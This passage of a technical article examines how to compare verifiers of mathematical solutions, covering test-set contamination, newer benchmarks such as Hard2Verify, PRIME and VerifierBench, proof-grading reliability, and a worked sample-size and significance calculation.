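A difference of that size is possible. The share of MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete from the first 60% of the text was 51 percentage points higher than Llama 3.1 8B's. If verifiers built on these two models made full use of the problems they had memorized, comparing them on MATH-500 would be only slightly more accurate than comparing them on a single fresh AIME. The error on MATH-500 would also be harder to notice, because a standard error reflects the noise in a 30-problem test but doesn't measure a false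 lead caused by memorization. Pooling several recent contests would reduce the noise without including the older problems.

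## Newer test sets and the design of a comparison

### Pooling contests

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) combines five recent contests because scores on 30 AIME problems vary too much. The set has 256 problems from 2024 and 2025, with 60 from the AIME and 196 from three sittings of HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. It has final answers but no labelled solutions, so it suits best-of-N comparisons. All five contests are older than the paper's two generators, so pooling them reduced the noise but not the risk of training overlap.

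The paper's own method, also called GenSelect, shows a language model up to 16 solutions at once and asks it to pick the best. Larger pools need a knockout tournament, which takes five comparisons for 64 solutions instead of the 63 needed when comparing pairs. In the main test, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each problem and then judged them, either together or one at a time.

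| Method | Accuracy | Problems right (of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (pass@64) | 85.2% | 218 |
| GenSelect, vote over eight runs | 73.4% | 188 |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1% | about 185 |
| QwQ-32B judging solutions one at a time | 69.1% | 177 |
| Majority vote | 68.4% | 175 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 66.8% | 171 |

GenSelect's 13-problem lead over majority vote is significant only if the two methods' results differed on 37 problems or fewer. The two-problem lead of one-at-a-time judging could easily be luck. Even 256 problems are too few to detect small gaps reliably. If two verifiers' results differ on 10% of the problems, the true gap must be about 5.5 points or more to have an 80% chance of being detected.

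Pooling still made a difference. In a second test, with a vote over 32 runs, GenSelect and majority vote each got 49 of the 60 AIME problems right, but on the 196 HMMT problems GenSelect got 138 right and majority vote 126.

### Human labels on harder problems

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a test set for comparisons that go beyond final answers. It uses 80 problems from ten olympiad-level competitions, all from 2024 or later. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the team kept 200 of them. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, labelled all 1,860 steps, and reviewers checked each label in three rounds. The work took more than 500 hours.

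More than three quarters of the solutions are to open-ended questions, so a verifier cannot pass by memorizing final answers. A step that relies on an earlier mistake is labeled wrong, even if it is valid in itself.

The team tested 29 models. The table gives F1 scores, calculated as in ProcessBench, for finding the first error and for accepting or rejecting the whole solution.

| Verifier | ProcessBench, first error | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, whole solution |
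|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | 60.6 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 52.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 57.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 | 29.8 |

The three process reward models rank in the same order as on ProcessBench but score less than half as high. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has a first-error score of 2.5. The published results imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions but located the error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

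GPT-5 did much better, although some of the solutions it judged were its own. Its results imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout, and that it accepted 36 of those and rejected 148 of the other 158. With so few correct solutions, the 95% interval for its acceptance rate on them is 72% to 93%.

### Does a better verifier train a better generator?

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,530 model-written solutions to questions from university textbooks and exams, about a third of them in mathematics. Eighteen experts labelled both the final answer and the reasoning. The models being tested receive the reference answer, so the hard part is spotting solutions that reach that answer by flawed reasoning, as Candidate B does for the number-base problem.

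Many models miss such lucky guesses. GPT-OSS-120B judged 81.6% of all the solutions correctly but only 45.9% of the lucky guesses. For CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to compare final answers, the figures were 73.3% and 4.7%.

The textbook questions are not fresh, and the selection of solutions further limits the test. The team ran GPT-OSS-120B eight times on each solution and kept only those on which its verdicts differed. This also removed solutions that it misjudged all eight times, so the test omits that model's most consistent mistakes.

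The team then used several of the tested models to supply rewards in training. A solution earned a reward only if its final answer was right and the tested model accepted its reasoning. The last two columns show two Qwen generators' average scores after training, across seven benchmarks including AIME and MATH-500.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on PRIME | 8-billion-parameter generator | 14-billion-parameter generator |
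|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 41.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Math-Verify (rule-based answer checker) | 65.9% | 35.0% | 39.1% |

Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the first column and the other two, with R² values of 0.937 and 0.920. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains.) They call PRIME a highly reliable predictor of a verifier's usefulness in training, but they calculated the correlation from only five models. For the smaller generator, an approximate 95% interval for R² runs from 0.34 to almost 1. Adding Math-Verify, which they left out, lowers the two values to 0.59 and 0.85.

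The ablation is better evidence that checking the reasoning helps. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards in both conditions, judging only the final answer in one and both the answer and the reasoning in the other. The stricter reward raised the larger generator's score from 28.9% to 37.1% on AIME 2024 and from 21.6% to 30.7% on AIME 2025. It lowered the score on one of the seven benchmarks, SuperGPQA, from 41.3% to 31.6%. The paper gives one result per condition, so readers can't tell how much a second training run would differ.

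### Lenient and strict judges of proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond competition mathematics. Its VerifierBench section has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would repair. The problems come from textbooks, university exams and a student contest, so their dates give little protection against training overlap. The problems usually have no short answer to memorize, but a model's training data may include a proof.

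The last column below counts a rejection only if its explanation also matched the experts' analysis, as judged by gpt-oss-120b.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
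| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every valid proof but also more than 60% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught far more errors but rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all for conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. In about a quarter of its correct rejections, its explanation did not match the experts'.

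Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier. On 94 VerifierBench proofs held out from its training, it had an F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. But many of the training proofs were for problems in the same benchmark, so the verifier may have trained on other proofs for the problems it was tested on.

### Two rejections out of fifty

A lenient verifier and a strict one are hard to rank because the lenient one rejects fewer valid proofs but accepts more wrong ones. One solution is to set each verifier's threshold so that it rejects at most 5% of valid proofs, and then compare how many wrong proofs each catches. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure because valid proofs of hard results are rare and experts have little time to read invalid ones.

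If a share p of the proofs is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one they find is

1 + (1 − p) × (1 − rejection rate) ÷ (p × acceptance rate)

Suppose one proof in ten is valid and a verifier accepts 96% of valid proofs. If it rejects 70.4% of invalid proofs instead of 38.4%, a person has to read an average of 3.8 accepted proofs to find a valid one, down from 6.8.

The verifier, OSVerify, works in two stages. A model first looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller parts of it. It then judges each proposed error 16 times, each time deciding whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of votes that any one error receives. The baseline, voting, takes 16 judgments of the whole proof instead.

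The table gives the share of wrong proofs caught under the 5% limit, with gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model. The proof counts come from Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

| Test set | Valid proofs | Wrong proofs | Valid proofs it may reject | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 | 58 | 2 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
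| Hard2Verify | 37 | 163 | 1 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 | 59 | 1 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify beats voting on all three sets, but the exact percentages depend on very few valid proofs. When Nie and colleagues allowed no rejections of valid proofs on Putnam100, OSVerify without extra training caught 0% of the wrong ones instead of 70.4%. This happens when a valid proof gets a top error score, because any threshold that accepts it also accepts every wrong proof. If an expert later found an error in that proof, relabeling it as wrong could raise the result sharply.

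Two rejections out of 50 valid proofs are also consistent with a true rate of wrong rejections anywhere from 0.5% to 13.7%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would require at least 59 valid proofs with no rejections, and none of the three sets has that many. The team also chose the thresholds using the test proofs, which favours every method with an adjustable threshold.

The labels in Hard2Verify seem to have changed. Liu counts 37 valid solutions, while the original results are consistent with 42. That difference of five is large when the limit allows only one rejection.

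Another weakness of Putnam100 is that its valid proofs are official solutions while its wrong ones come from language models, so a verifier could partly tell them apart by style. The extra training used other Putnam solutions and helped far more on Putnam100 than on the other two sets. The cause could be style or training on similar problems.

OSVerify has also found errors outside these sets, including at least one expert-confirmed error in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. But these findings don't show how many errors it misses or how often it rejects a sound argument.

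### How far the labels can be trusted

Experts do not always agree on whether a proof deserves full credit. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two people independently graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%.

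Simple right-or-wrong labels are more reliable, and the paper cites about 90% agreement. But disagreement over a tenth of the labels would affect three or four of FirstProof-Eval's 35 valid proofs, again more than the single rejection the 5% limit allows.

Voting over repeated grades can help if a model's grades are unstable, but it cannot correct generosity, which the paper's appendix reports as the main fault. The appendix also reports that 16 repeated grades of the same solution mostly agreed, although the paper presents its new grading method partly as a cure for instability. In one case, the model treated an algebraic error as a typo and consistently gave full marks, while the human grade was 5. The team used a low temperature to reduce variation, so repeated grades might differ more under ordinary settings.

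The new method has the model write a defence of each of the eight possible grades, then scores the defences. For the open model Qwen3.5-27B, this raised agreement with the human grades from 0.30 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's grades went from 1.8 points too generous on average to 1.0 point too strict. The comparison used only six problems, so results could differ on other olympiads.

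### A comparison from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know which of two verifiers, P and Q, is better at choosing among 16 solutions to each contest problem. Both came out in 2025 with public weights, so contests from 2026 are newer than both. If those contests are as large as recent ones, AIME and the two yearly sittings of HMMT provide about 158 problems. Two other university contests, BrUMO and CMIMC, add about 70, for about 228 in total.

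New problems can still resemble old ones. The team searches the web and any published training data for earlier versions and drops every match for both verifiers, even if only one of them could have been trained on it, so that P and Q are scored on the same problems. Suppose this removes 18 problems and leaves 210.

Next, the team needs a generator that is often wrong but sometimes right. It samples 16 solutions per problem from several models on the 2025 contests and counts each model's mixed problems. A comparison needs a roughly fixed number of mixed problems, so halving their share doubles the total number of problems required. The generator should also resemble the models whose solutions the chosen verifier will judge in practice, and preferably come from a different family than P and Q. Suppose 60% of problems are mixed for the best candidate.

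The team also uses the 2025 contests to choose a scoring rule for each verifier. Before looking at any 2026 results, it writes down both rules, how it will break ties, how many critiques a generative verifier may write, and which statistical test it will use. It then samples 16 solutions to each of the 210 problems, marks all 3,360 with an answer checker, and makes no further changes to the pool. Publishing the pool with both verifiers' scores lets other researchers check the result or add a third verifier.

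Before running the test, the team calculates what it can detect. If P and Q disagree on 30% of the mixed problems, they disagree on 18% of all problems. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points, the number of problems needed is

n = 7.85 × (0.18 − 0.0064) ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 213

So 210 problems are just about enough. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 557, which is more than two years of these contests. A team that needs to detect gaps that small has to find more contests, wait for new ones, or use older problems and accept the risk of overlap with training data.

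*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that takes a table of results for each problem and returns paired tests and intervals. Its quick sample-size formula ignores pairing. For scores of 63% and 71%, such a formula gives about 540 problems instead of 213, so the team should use the library's simulation option or the paired formula above.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Q succeeds | Q fails |
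|---|---|---|
| **P succeeds** | 120 | 26 |
| **P fails** | 12 | 52 |

P gets 146 problems right (69.5%) and Q gets 132 (62.9%). They disagree on 38 problems, of which P gets 26 right and Q gets 12, and the exact sign test gives p = 0.034. The gap is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 12.3. The team should publish all four counts, because the two percentages alone don't show how often the verifiers disagreed.

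This interval treats the 210 problems as independent, but they come from only five contests. Problems in one contest share authors and a style, so a verifier that does well on one may do well on many of the others. Qiu studied this effect in 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict, to within 3%, how much a typical new system's score would vary when the tasks came from two, four or eight projects.

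Nobody appears to have measured the effect for mathematics contests. In the coding tasks, the correlation within projects was about 0.012 after an adjustment for difficulty. If the correlation within contests is 0.01 for the difference between P and Q, then with an average of 42 problems per contest,

design effect = 1 + 41 × 0.01 = 1.41

The margin of error grows by a factor of √1.41, or about 1.19, and the interval now runs from −0.1 to 13.4 points. P is still probably better, but the result is no longer significant. With only five contests, resampling whole contests would not give a dependable interval. When Qiu resampled whole software projects, of which there were four, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 82% of the time. It is better to estimate the correlation from earlier contests, and to publish the discordant counts for each contest so that readers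 can see whether P's lead comes from just one.

The team should also report majority vote on the same pool. If majority vote gets 138 problems right, six more than Q, the practical choice is between P and no verifier. If anyone will read the chosen solutions, experts can check the steps of the 76 solutions that P and Q chose on the discordant problems. Two people should read each solution independently.
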